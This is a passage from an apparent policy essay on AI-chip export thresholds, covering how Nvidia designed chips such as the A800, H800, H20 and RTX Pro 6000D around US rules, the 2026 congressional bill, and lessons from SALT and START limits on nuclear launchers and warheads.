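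The control made it harder for Chinese companies to buy memory for their own processors, but it did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company needed a licence to import six loose stacks, but not to import an H20 with six stacks attached. Memory in a finished chip is harder to reuse in another design, but a company that only wanted to run models could get around the control effectively by buying H20s.

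Officials dealt with the H20 in April 2025. They used a letter, a procedure that lets the Bureau impose a licence requirement on a company without first publishing a rule. A licence became necessary for any chip with at least one of the following:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s;
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s;
- a total of 1,700 GB/s for the two together.

The H20 had nearly three times the memory bandwidth allowed, and its memory and interconnect bandwidth totaled 5,028 GB/s. But its interconnect bandwidth of 1,028 GB/s was below the limit. If officials had brought back only an interconnect test with that limit, the H20 would have remained free to export. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and components that it could no longer sell as planned.

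Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used graphics-card memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. Its memory bandwidth was reportedly 1,398 GB/s, only 2 GB/s below the limit. Nvidia also released a new version of the RTX 5090D, its gaming card for China, with memory bandwidth cut from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s.

This time the new thresholds greatly reduced the performance Nvidia could offer. For the 70 GB model in the previous section, the H20's memory bandwidth allows a single user at most 57 tokens a second, while the RTX Pro 6000D's would allow about 20. Nvidia had again come as close to the limit as it could, but this limit was on memory bandwidth, the property that made the H20 valuable.

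The United States later eased its restriction on the H20 by approving license applications, without changing the thresholds. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the chip, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and in September China's internet regulator reportedly told large firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D.

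### January 2026: limits above existing chips

In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's throughput. The January 2026 rule put this into effect. It still required a licence, but allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

Officials set the new thresholds to fit existing chips, whereas Nvidia had designed chips to fit the earlier ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just below both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

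The Bureau also tried to discourage new designs that would fit just under these limits. Its summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The regulation itself has no such date, but it has a similar effect because it ties the amount a company can export to its American sales of the same product, and a chip designed only for China would have none. Applicants must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell a modified chip under an old name.

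#### Counting every link to memory

The 2022 rule excluded memory traffic from its count of interconnect bandwidth and did not count it anywhere else. The notes to the 2026 rule assign every connection between a chip and dynamic random-access memory (DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory) to one of two totals.

- *Total DRAM bandwidth* covers all traffic between the chip and DRAM, including both high-bandwidth memory in the same package and separate graphics memory on the circuit board.
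- *Interconnect bandwidth* covers traffic in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, including the link to its host computer, but not traffic to other chips in the same package.

Some memory traffic could count toward either interconnect bandwidth or total DRAM bandwidth. Nvidia's GH200, for example, joins a GPU to a general-purpose processor with its own DRAM, which the GPU can read over a 900 GB/s link. Under the notes, an exporter leaves this traffic out of total DRAM bandwidth if interconnect bandwidth already includes it. All other DRAM traffic counts toward total DRAM bandwidth, wherever the memory is and however the chip reaches it, so an exporter can't exclude traffic by renaming the connection.

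The limits in the January rule are not as good as the definitions they use, because they include a threshold for total DRAM bandwidth but none for interconnect bandwidth. A chip might read memory in its own package at 6,000 GB/s and more memory over an external link at 1,000 GB/s. It would not qualify if both connections counted as DRAM bandwidth, for a total of 7,000 GB/s, but it would qualify if the external link counted as interconnect, because the DRAM total would then be 6,000 GB/s. The April 2025 thresholds also limited the sum of DRAM and interconnect bandwidth, so moving traffic from one total to the other would not have helped.

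A designer may gain little from this, since external links are usually much slower than memory in the package, and officials can still refuse a licence. The omission would matter more in an agreement that gave officials no such discretion.

Links between processors in the same package do not count towards either total. The B200, for example, contains two large dies connected at 10,000 GB/s. The rule treats them as one chip and adds their throughput together, so leaving out the link between them is reasonable. But this exclusion gives designers a reason to put more processors in each package.

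The new policy has affected trade less than would be expected from its thresholds. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described China as both approving and throttling imports of the chips that Washington had agreed to consider. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, as Faisal (2026) reported on the technology site Paktechstan in December. The company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

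### Did the new thresholds close the gaps?

The corrections mostly succeeded in limiting chip design. After October 2023, Nvidia could no longer offer China a chip with an H100's throughput but slower links. After April 2025, it could no longer freely sell China a chip with low throughput but very fast memory. The April thresholds addressed the same weakness that Ning and Wentzlaff found when they searched for the best compliant chips. Better chips later became available to China again because officials changed their policy, not because Nvidia found another way round the rules.

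But officials were slow to correct the rules. The A800 appeared about a month after the first rule, and news of the H20 emerged within weeks of the second. Officials took 12 months to deal with the A800 and H800, then another 18 to deal with the H20. Nvidia could move quickly because it was modifying chips it already made, disabling some features and adding memory. Officials had to notice the product, work out what it was good for, agree on a response and write a rule that would survive legal scrutiny. Meanwhile, Chinese companies continued to buy the chips, and they kept them after the rules changed.

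Much of the delay resulted from avoidable drafting choices, so it does not show that rules based on hardware specifications will always lag behind chip designers. The text of the 2022 rule made it clear that a chip could avoid control by staying below only one of the two thresholds. In 2023, a short roofline calculation would have shown that a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 could still beat an H100 at decode if it had enough memory bandwidth. Separate ceilings on throughput, memory bandwidth and interconnect in October 2022 could have blocked the A800, H800 and H20 without anyone having to predict those products.

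The growing value of decode was harder to predict. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, in September 2024, almost a year after the second rule. Such models made fast decode much more important, so the lack of a memory limit mattered more even though the H20 had not changed. Good drafting can remove obvious gaps in advance, but ceilings can still become too loose when developers change how they use chips.

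An agreement between governments would probably take even longer to correct. The United States could change its export rules alone, and in April 2025 it did so by letter. Under a treaty, both sides would have to accept a correction, including the side whose new chips had made it necessary. This is a strong reason for a treaty to limit all the main dimensions from the start, even if one or two ceilings initially have little effect.

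### The thresholds in Congress's defence bill

Congress is now close to putting chip thresholds into law, which would make some of them harder to change. A similar measure in 2025, the GAIN AI Act, would have made it American policy to deny licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more (Congressional Record, 2025). Nvidia lobbied against it, and lawmakers removed it from that year's defence bill.

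Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* in April 2026. It defines two groups of chips. "Covered" chips would need a licence and a review by Congress before any sale to China. This group includes every chip above the throughput and density thresholds of the 2023 rule or above any of the three bandwidth thresholds from April 2025, so it includes the H20.

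"Restricted" chips are a more powerful subset with either a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The density test seems to separate Nvidia's Hopper generation from the Blackwell generation that followed. The H200 has a density of 19.4, and the B200 has a density of about 22.5, assuming each of its two dies is about 800 mm². A chip with only one of those dies would have a TPP of about 18,000, which is below 21,000, but its density would still make it restricted.

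The bill also restricts any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that exceeds the much lower throughput and density thresholds from 2023. Nvidia could continue to apply for licences for the H200, but a new chip with the same specifications would be restricted. This provision does more than the January rule to remove the incentive for designing chips just below a generous limit.

However, the bill's definition of a restricted chip does not mention memory bandwidth. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as codifying President Trump's restrictions, but the bill omits the January rule's limit of 6,500 GB/s. A new chip with the H20's throughput and density and twice its memory bandwidth would be covered but not restricted, so officials could still license it. The bill is therefore much stricter about new designs with high throughput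 than about chips that, like the H20, substitute memory bandwidth for throughput.

The measure advanced steadily during 2026. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment with the same TPP threshold of 21,000. In July, senators added the proposal to their version of the defence bill, along with two others on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. Beijing objected to the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval leaders needed to include all three in the bill. Faisal reported that the resulting ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months.

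House Republicans published the text of the defence bill days later. It would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most advanced chips to companies from China and several other countries, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the restrictions have a good chance of becoming law, though the thresholds may have changed in negotiations since April.

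The April bill would also make its thresholds slow to revise. The Bureau could not change them until two years after the government sent Congress a strategy for AI competition with China. It would then have to consult Congress, give 30 days' notice and win a majority vote on a committee of several agencies. In the two years after October 2022, Nvidia released three chips that exposed gaps in the thresholds then in force.

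The bill partly addresses this by defining a covered chip to include any product that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to one already on the control list. Officials could use that phrase to require a licence for a chip that stays just below every threshold. The United States can include such a vague test in its export law because its own officials decide what counts as similar. In an agreement between rivals, each government would have an incentive to interpret the test in favour of its own chips.

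## What did nuclear treaties learn from capping launchers alone?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles but did not limit the warheads those missiles carried. Over the next five years, American missile warheads increased by 73% and Soviet ones by 83%. Negotiators spent the next two decades adding limits on other properties of the same weapons. These treaties are the closest precedent for rivals agreeing to cap several properties of AI hardware together.

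### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile. Early missiles carried one warhead each, so the number of launchers was roughly the number of warheads. That changed with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and a small manoeuvring stage that releases each one towards a different target.

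Throw-weight is the useful load a missile can deliver. The 1979 SALT II treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), defines it as the combined weight of the warheads, the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys. If a country has *L* launchers with an average of *w* warheads each, then

$$\text{warheads} = L \times w, \qquad w \le \frac{T}{m},$$

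where *T* is the throw-weight of one missile and *m* is the weight of one warhead with its share of the release mechanism. A country that can't increase *L* can still build bigger missiles, make lighter warheads, or use spare capacity on the missiles it has. The treaties eventually limited all four quantities, but the first one limited little besides *L*.

### The freeze of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the five-year Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, in May 1972. The agreement only bans new construction, so the silo numbers below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

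| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its starting number of sea-based launchers only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The agreement did not cover bombers, and the two sides put off the question of mobile land-based missiles.

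Launchers were the easiest thing to limit because each side checked the other mainly by satellite, and satellite images show silos but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

*Interim Agreement* (1972), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, permitted "modernization and replacement" of missiles. It limited their size only weakly, by barring either side from increasing a silo's dimensions by more than 10–15%. The negotiators did not settle whether that applied to width and depth separately. If it did, a silo could become 15% wider and 15% deeper, which would give it 52% more volume. The negotiators also failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. Soviet forces later replaced many single-warhead UR-100 missiles with the considerably larger UR-100N, which carried six warheads.

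### Warheads under the freeze

The best public year-by-year figures come from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear forces. Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, give these end-of-year totals for missiles on land and at sea:

| | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
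| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |

The Soviet figures are rougher than the American ones because they rest on American intelligence and assume that missiles with MIRVs carried a full load. But Soviet archives confirm the trend. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defence official, to show that almost 500 Soviet land-based missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads by 1978–79.

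Soviet launchers increased by 17% between 1972 and 1979 because the agreement let each side finish launchers already under construction and trade old silos for submarine tubes. Soviet warheads tripled, so most of the increase in warheads came from putting more on each missile.

### How much of the growth did the freeze cause?

Some American officials predicted the outcome. Gerard Smith, head of the government's arms control agency and of its delegation to the talks, told the National Security Council in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) documents similar warnings throughout the American archives. In May 1971 John McCloy, chairman of the president's advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon that simple ceilings on missiles would allow a new competition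 in MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, saw this as an advantage. He told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States was ahead. Kieninger concludes that SALT I "spurred the arms race".

The dates make it hard to accept that as the reason either side built MIRVs. President Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and flight tests began in August 1968. The first Minuteman III, a land-based missile with up to three warheads, went on alert in August 1970, according to Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997). Podvig's archival data show that Soviet work on the three main missiles with MIRVs began in 1969 and 1970, though the first did not enter service until 1974.

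The American launcher ceiling wasn't binding either. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967, five years before the agreement, at 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes, and it never used its right to 710 tubes. Its number of missile warheads grew by about 1,060 a year in 1971 and 1972, and by about 590 a year over the next five years. If the agreement had pushed the United States into MIRVs, we would expect this growth to speed up after 1972, but it slowed.

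The Soviet case is less clear because the Soviet Union was still building launchers, although it was adding fewer silos each year. Norris and colleagues' figures show net increases of 308 in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972. The freeze may have led Soviet planners to put MIRVs on more of their missiles, but the MIRV programme would have gone ahead anyway. Without the freeze, the Soviet Union might have had the MIRVs and more launchers as well.

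The United States still added warheads instead of launchers, but budget pressure explains this better than the treaty does. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later wrote that MIRVs were a fairly cheap way to modernise and avoided "a costly expansion of our missile forces" when Congress disliked military spending. A tight budget thus favoured putting more warheads on each missile, much as a launcher ceiling would. MIRVs also made the unequal ceilings easier to defend in Washington, since Kissinger could answer complaints about the larger Soviet launcher total by pointing to the American lead in warheads.

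#### The ban that neither side got

The more serious failure of SALT I was a missed chance to ban MIRVs. In June 1969 Smith proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no new launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. By then the United States had carried out only seven MIRV flight tests. Satellites and radar could probably have detected further tests and so verified a test ban. Once a country had finished testing, only inspectors on its territory could tell how many warheads each missile carried, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them.

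Nixon didn't let Smith make the offer. In April 1970 the White House proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, and insisted on inspections that it knew the Soviet Union would reject. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up. After American tests succeeded that summer, Moscow would no longer accept a test ban, because it would have preserved the American lead. In 1973 Kissinger asked for a freeze on Soviet tests of land-based MIRVs, and Brezhnev flatly refused.

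A MIRV ban was probably not politically possible even in 1969. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, thought Nixon could not have forced both a ban and sharp limits on missile defence through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. The State Department wanted to keep the possibility open. In a secret memo, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) judged that a MIRV ban with very low levels of missile defence would best serve American security.

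Ignorance is a weaker excuse for capping only launchers. Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that everyone involved knew what would happen. A 1969 forecast from Smith's agency supports him. The agency considered the effect of 400 large Soviet missiles carrying 3,200 accurate warheads, and it expected such missiles to be able to carry eight each by 1978. The total of 3,200 was close to the number of warheads that Podvig found on Soviet MIRVs at the end of the 1970s, although the missiles were of several types and less accurate than Americans feared.

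### The layers added later

Each later agreement closed some of the routes that the one before had left open.

| Agreement | Limit on each side | Route it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, 1974 | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers | Adding bombers in place of missiles |
| | 1,320 launchers with MIRVs | Converting every missile to MIRVs |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 launchers and bombers from 1981 | Keeping the full Vladivostok total |
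| | 1,320 launchers with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | Putting many cruise missiles on bombers to get around the MIRV limit |
| | 1,200 missile launchers with MIRVs | Using the whole 1,320 for missiles |
| | 820 land-based launchers with MIRVs | Concentrating MIRVs on land |
| | Maximum warheads per missile | Loading more warheads on permitted missiles |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers | Keeping a large force with few warheads on each missile |
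| | 6,000 warheads | Raising total warheads by any mix of missiles and bombers |
| | 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles | Using the whole total for fast weapons |
| | 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles | Concentrating warheads on the largest missiles |
| | 1,100 warheads on mobile land-based missiles | Moving too many warheads to launchers that are hard to find |
| | 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight | Keeping large missiles partly empty, to refill later |

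#### Vladivostok

President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the two Vladivostok totals in November 1974, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* summarises. Each total was the same for both sides, which answered the complaint that SALT I had allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. But a missile with ten warheads counted the same as one with three, and Soviet missiles were generally larger. The deal therefore left the Soviet advantage in throw-weight intact. It also left negotiators arguing for years over American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber.

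#### SALT II

SALT II kept the Vladivostok structure and added nested sublimits, which are lower ceilings on particular categories inside a larger total. Let *a* be land-based launchers with MIRVs, *b* submarine launchers with MIRVs, *c* bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and *d* all other launchers and bombers. Leaving aside ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, the limits from 1981 were

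$$
\begin{aligned}
a &\le 820\\
a+b &\le 1{,}200\\
a+b+c &\le 1{,}320\\
a+b+c+d &\le 2{,}250.
\end{aligned}
$$

Substitution under these limits worked mostly in one direction. A country with 820 land-based launchers with MIRVs, the most allowed, could have 380 more on submarines. It could replace 100 of its land-based launchers with 100 at sea, but it could not replace submarine launchers with land-based ones because it was already at the land limit. The treaty therefore steered both sides towards submarines, while letting each choose its own mix within the ceilings. American officials considered submarine missiles less dangerous in a crisis than land-based MIRVs, which could destroy silos in a surprise attack but were themselves easy targets.

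The treaty also limited *w*, the number of warheads per missile. Existing land-based missiles could carry no more warheads than the most they had been tested with, which was four, six or ten for the three Soviet types with MIRVs. Each side could introduce one new type of land-based missile, with at most ten warheads. Submarine missiles could carry at most 14. Bombers with long-range cruise missiles could carry an average of at most 28 of them.

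Several smaller clauses protected these numbers. Neither side could test or deploy existing land-based missiles with warheads lighter than those it had already tested on them, which limited *m* and made it harder to add warheads later. If a country had tested any missile of a type with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as having them. According to Podvig's data, the Soviet Union had about 30 heavy missiles in the mid-1980s that each carried a single very large warhead, and the rule counted them all as MIRVed. The treaty also defined a "new type" as a missile that differed from existing ones by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, or that used a different number of stages or type of fuel. This is much easier to apply than a test of whether two products are "substantially similar".

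SALT II also clarified the limit on silo size by capping the increase in volume at 32%. Making a silo 15% wider and no deeper increases its volume by that amount, since 1.15² is about 1.32. A country could divide the increase between width and depth, but could no longer claim 15% on each.

These limits were still loose. A country that reached every maximum would have had about 16,900 warheads on those weapons alone, with ten on each of 820 land-based missiles, 14 on each of 380 submarine missiles and 28 cruise missiles on each of 120 bombers. By Norris and colleagues' count, the United States had about 10,800 on all its missiles and bombers in 1979.

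In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, which never entered into force. Both countries still observed many of its limits until 1986. Norris and Cochran list 308, 360 and 150 launchers at full deployment for the three Soviet land-based missile types with MIRVs, a total of 818, two below the limit of 820.

Soviet land-based missiles carried about 6,400 warheads in 1986, less than half the 14,000 in some American intelligence projections for the mid-1980s. The sublimits probably explain part of the difference, but American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in those years, so its warhead forecasts may have been too high anyway.

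#### START I

START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to limit the total number of warheads. It gave each side seven years to reach the final limits, with intermediate limits along the way. Its ceiling of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles allowed 154 missiles with ten warheads each, half the number the Soviet Union had.

The treaty mostly counted warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile, which made throw-weight important. A country could reduce the official number of warheads on a large missile, leave the spare capacity empty, and refill it if the treaty collapsed. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* therefore caps each side's combined throw-weight at 3,600 tonnes. In 1990 the Soviet total was about 6,600 tonnes and the American total about 2,400, so only the Soviet Union had to make cuts to meet the limit.

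START I's counting rules deliberately favored bombers, which take hours to reach their targets and are of little use in a surprise attack. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although Norris and colleagues estimated that American bombers on alert carried about 22 weapons each. Partly as a result, the treaty would cut actual warheads by about a third, not by the half that officials often advertised. A counting rule for AI hardware could likewise encourage safer items by counting them at a discount, but the official total would then be a poor measure of what each side has.

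### Why New START had only three central limits

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dropped the sublimits and the throw-weight ceiling. It limited each side to:

- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads, with each bomber counted as one;
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not.

Better counting allowed New START to have a shorter list of limits. Under START I, officials had multiplied the number of missiles of each type by an agreed number of warheads. New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, and inspectors could check a sample. Caps on warheads per missile and throw-weight had partly been substitutes for a direct count, so they became less necessary.

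Politics also mattered. American officials worried less about a first strike than in the 1980s, and Russia had fewer than 100 heavy missiles left. Both governments wanted more freedom to choose their own forces.

The ceiling of 800 kept each side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers. The Federation of American Scientists calculated from September 2012 data that the United States had to eliminate 234 launchers and bombers to comply. The United States expected to do this mainly by closing four tubes on each submarine, converting bombers to conventional use and destroying about 100 old silos. Most of these cuts would remove little that it was using.

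But New START let both sides keep missiles that could carry more warheads than were loaded on them. By 2018 Russia had reached the warhead limit partly by loading some of its missiles below capacity, and the United States had reduced the Minuteman III from as many as three warheads to one. The legal limit on putting those warheads back ended when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

### The comparison with AI chips

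A limit on the number of chips would be the closest equivalent of the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. Under such a limit, a country could multiply its throughput without adding chips by replacing H100s with Rubins. A ceiling on total throughput, like START I's ceiling on total warheads, would prevent this, but it would not limit memory bandwidth or interconnect.

Leaving other quantities uncapped would probably matter less for chips than it did for missiles. Total warheads equal launchers times warheads per launcher, so each extra warhead on a missile adds one to the total even when launchers are capped. A chip's speed on a given job is limited by whichever is scarcer, throughput or memory bandwidth. A throughput ceiling alone would therefore restrain AI more than a launcher ceiling restrained warheads, although the H20 showed how much performance such a ceiling could still allow.

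As with the MIRV ban, a limit on a new chip property is easiest to accept before either side has a clear lead in it. If one country is far ahead in linking thousands of chips into one system, a ceiling at the current level preserves its lead, and a higher ceiling restrains nobody for years. That is a reason to include such properties early, when a generous ceiling would constrain neither side much.

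The comparison between missiles and AI chips is weakest on scale and speed of change. SALT II covered fewer than 2,500 launchers and bombers a side, most of them easy to see from above, whereas AI chips number in the millions and sit in ordinary-looking buildings. Missiles also change slowly (the Minuteman III has been in service since 1970), which made it practical to write limits for named types. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile over its term of more than six years. Nvidia released three chips for China alone in two years, and its customers replace their hardware within a few years, so a list of permitted chips would go out of date before a treaty of that length expired.

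Chips are also commercial products. Only governments bought MIRVs, and limiting them could save those governments money. Limits on AI chips would reduce manufacturers' sales and leave hospitals, banks and software companies with less computing power. Kissinger could tell senators in 1972 that more nuclear weapons no longer reliably brought more usable political strength, which made a ceiling easier to accept. AI chips have not reached that point, because companies can still find paying work for more of them.

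## How can several limits be combined into one rule?

SALT II limited individual categories of launcher as well as their combined totals. An agreement on AI hardware could do the same, or it could combine several properties into one score and limit that score. The formula chosen determines how much of one property a designer can gain by giving up another, which can range from nothing to an unlimited amount.

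### The region each rule permits

Let *x* be a chip's throughput and *y* its memory bandwidth, each divided by the reference chip's value, so the reference chip has *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. On a graph of *y* against *x*, every possible chip is a point, and a rule permits the chips whose points lie in some region.

Separate ceilings permit a box:

$$x \le 1, \qquad y \le 1.$$

A designer who gives up throughput gains no memory bandwidth, because *y* cannot exceed 1 whatever *x* is. But the two limits are independent, so a chip can reach both at once, at the far corner of the box.

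A weighted sum permits a triangle. If throughput has weight *w*, then

$$wx + (1-w)y \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y \le \frac{1-wx}{1-w}.$$

Anywhere on the boundary, a designer who gives up one unit of *x* can gain *w*/(1 − *w*) units of *y*. With equal weights the trade is one for one, so a chip with almost no throughput could have nearly twice the reference chip's memory bandwidth.

A weighted product permits everything below a curve:

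$$x^{w}y^{1-w} \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y \le x^{-w/(1-w)}.$$

Here, the amount of *y* gained per unit of *x* given up is *w*/(1 − *w*) multiplied by *y*/*x*, so it rises as *y* grows relative to *x*. With equal weights, halving *x* always doubles the permitted *y*. The curve never reaches either axis, so *y* has no maximum.

A limit on the largest normalised value, max(*x*, *y*) ≤ 1, permits the same chips as separate ceilings. Unlike separate ceilings, it gives each chip a single score, and reducing the limit from 1 to 0.8 lowers every ceiling by 20%. TPP already handles number formats this way, since a chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length.

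A limit on a ratio, such as *y*/*x* ≤ 1, permits designs on or below a sloping line through the origin. Reducing *x* lowers the permitted *y*, but doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged, so the limit does not restrict a chip's size. Performance density is one such ratio. At a limit of 5.92, each extra square millimetre of die allows 5.92 more TPP. A single die of the largest printable size, 858 mm², could reach a TPP of about 5,080, and a package with several dies could go higher. This is one reason to pair a density limit with a limit on TPP itself.

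| Rule | Region | Most *y* at *x* = 1 | At *x* = 0.5 | At *x* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ceilings, or a limit on the largest value | Box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Triangle | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Weighted product, equal weights | Area under a curve | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Ratio, *y*/*x* ≤ 1 | Wedge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A limit on the ratio of memory bandwidth to throughput would have covered the H20, which has eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of throughput as the H100. Alone, that limit would have encouraged Nvidia to comply by raising throughput, by re-enabling the chip's disabled arithmetic units, so it works only alongside a ceiling on throughput.

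### The 1,700 GB/s corner

The American thresholds of April 2025, which stopped free sales of the H20 to China, combine a box with a sum. Intel reportedly gave clients the figures, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China*, and the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) contains the same three. If *m* is memory bandwidth and *c* is interconnect bandwidth, both in GB/s, a chip avoids the licence requirement when

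$$m < 1{,}400, \qquad c < 1{,}100, \qquad m + c < 1{,}700.$$

The two separate ceilings alone would allow a chip just inside the far corner of the box, with a total bandwidth of nearly 2,500 GB/s. The limit on their sum is a sloping line from the point with 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 300 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth to the point with 600 GB/s of memory and 1,100 GB/s of interconnect. It removes a triangle with two sides of 800 GB/s, or about 21% of the box, and leaves a five-sided region.

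Along the sloping edge, a designer can trade memory bandwidth for interconnect bandwidth one for one. On the flat edges, reducing one does not allow more of the other. For example, a chip that already has 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth cannot gain more by reducing its memory bandwidth below 600 GB/s.

Three invented chips show what each part of the rule does:

| Invented chip | Memory, GB/s | Interconnect, GB/s | Total | Two ceilings only | Sum only | All three limits |
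|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 | Free | Free | Free |
| Fast at both | 1,350 | 1,050 | 2,400 | Free | Licence | Licence |
| Memory-heavy | 1,600 | 64 | 1,664 | Licence | Free | Licence |

The chip with fast memory and fast links would suit a mixture-of-experts model spread over many processors, where decode needs both. Its designer could free it from the licence requirement by cutting either link bandwidth by two-thirds, to just under 350 GB/s, or memory bandwidth to just under 650 GB/s, leaving the other unchanged.

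The sum gives a gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth the same weight as a gigabyte per second of interconnect bandwidth. This probably gives interconnect too little weight, because most jobs send far fewer bytes between chips than they fetch from memory, so each unit of interconnect bandwidth supports more work. But unequal weights would let a company change its score by relabelling memory traffic as interconnect traffic.

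A sum limit can also be too loose to exclude much. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* reported that the SAFE CHIPS Act, a Senate bill, set ceilings of 4,100 GB/s for memory bandwidth and 1,100 GB/s for interconnect bandwidth, with a limit of 5,000 GB/s on their sum. The two ceilings already keep the sum to 5,200 GB/s, so the sum limit rules out less than half a percent of the combinations they allow. The same article listed the H20 as compliant, which it is if only its 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s of NVLink count. The H20 also has a 128 GB/s link to its host computer, and including that brings the total to 5,028 GB/s. Whether the bill allowed the H20, as it seemed designed to, would therefore depend on whether its definition of interconnect bandwidth included the host link.

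An open corner does little harm if existing chips already fill it. AMD's MI325X nearly did when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set its January ceilings, so a new chip in that corner would be only slightly better than the MI325X. But in April 2025, the corner would have allowed a much more useful chip than either edge.

### How an index rewards specialised chips

Suppose an agreement caps each chip's score at 1, where the score is a weighted sum of throughput (*x*) and memory bandwidth (*y*), each measured relative to a reference chip and given a weight of 0.5. A country builds one chip for prefill, with *x* = 1.8 and *y* = 0.2, and another for decode, with *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 1.8. Each scores 1. If throughput alone limits prefill speed and memory bandwidth alone limits decode speed, the pair does both jobs 1.8 times as fast as two reference chips that divide the work in the same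 way.

Under a weighted product, the chips could have values of 5 and 0.2, and the pair would be five times as fast. Separate ceilings on each chip would allow no gain, but separate ceilings on fleet totals would still allow the 80% gain, because the pair has the same total throughput and total memory bandwidth as two reference chips.

*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes three pairs of this kind that companies announced in 2026. Amazon pairs Trainium3 for prefill with Cerebras hardware for decode, Nvidia combines Rubin with racks of Groq processors, and Intel works with SambaNova. Earlier research found that giving the two phases separate pools of chips increased the number of requests served on time by two to seven times. The pools must exchange key-value caches, so a tight limit on interconnect would reduce the benefit.

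### Where the weights could come from

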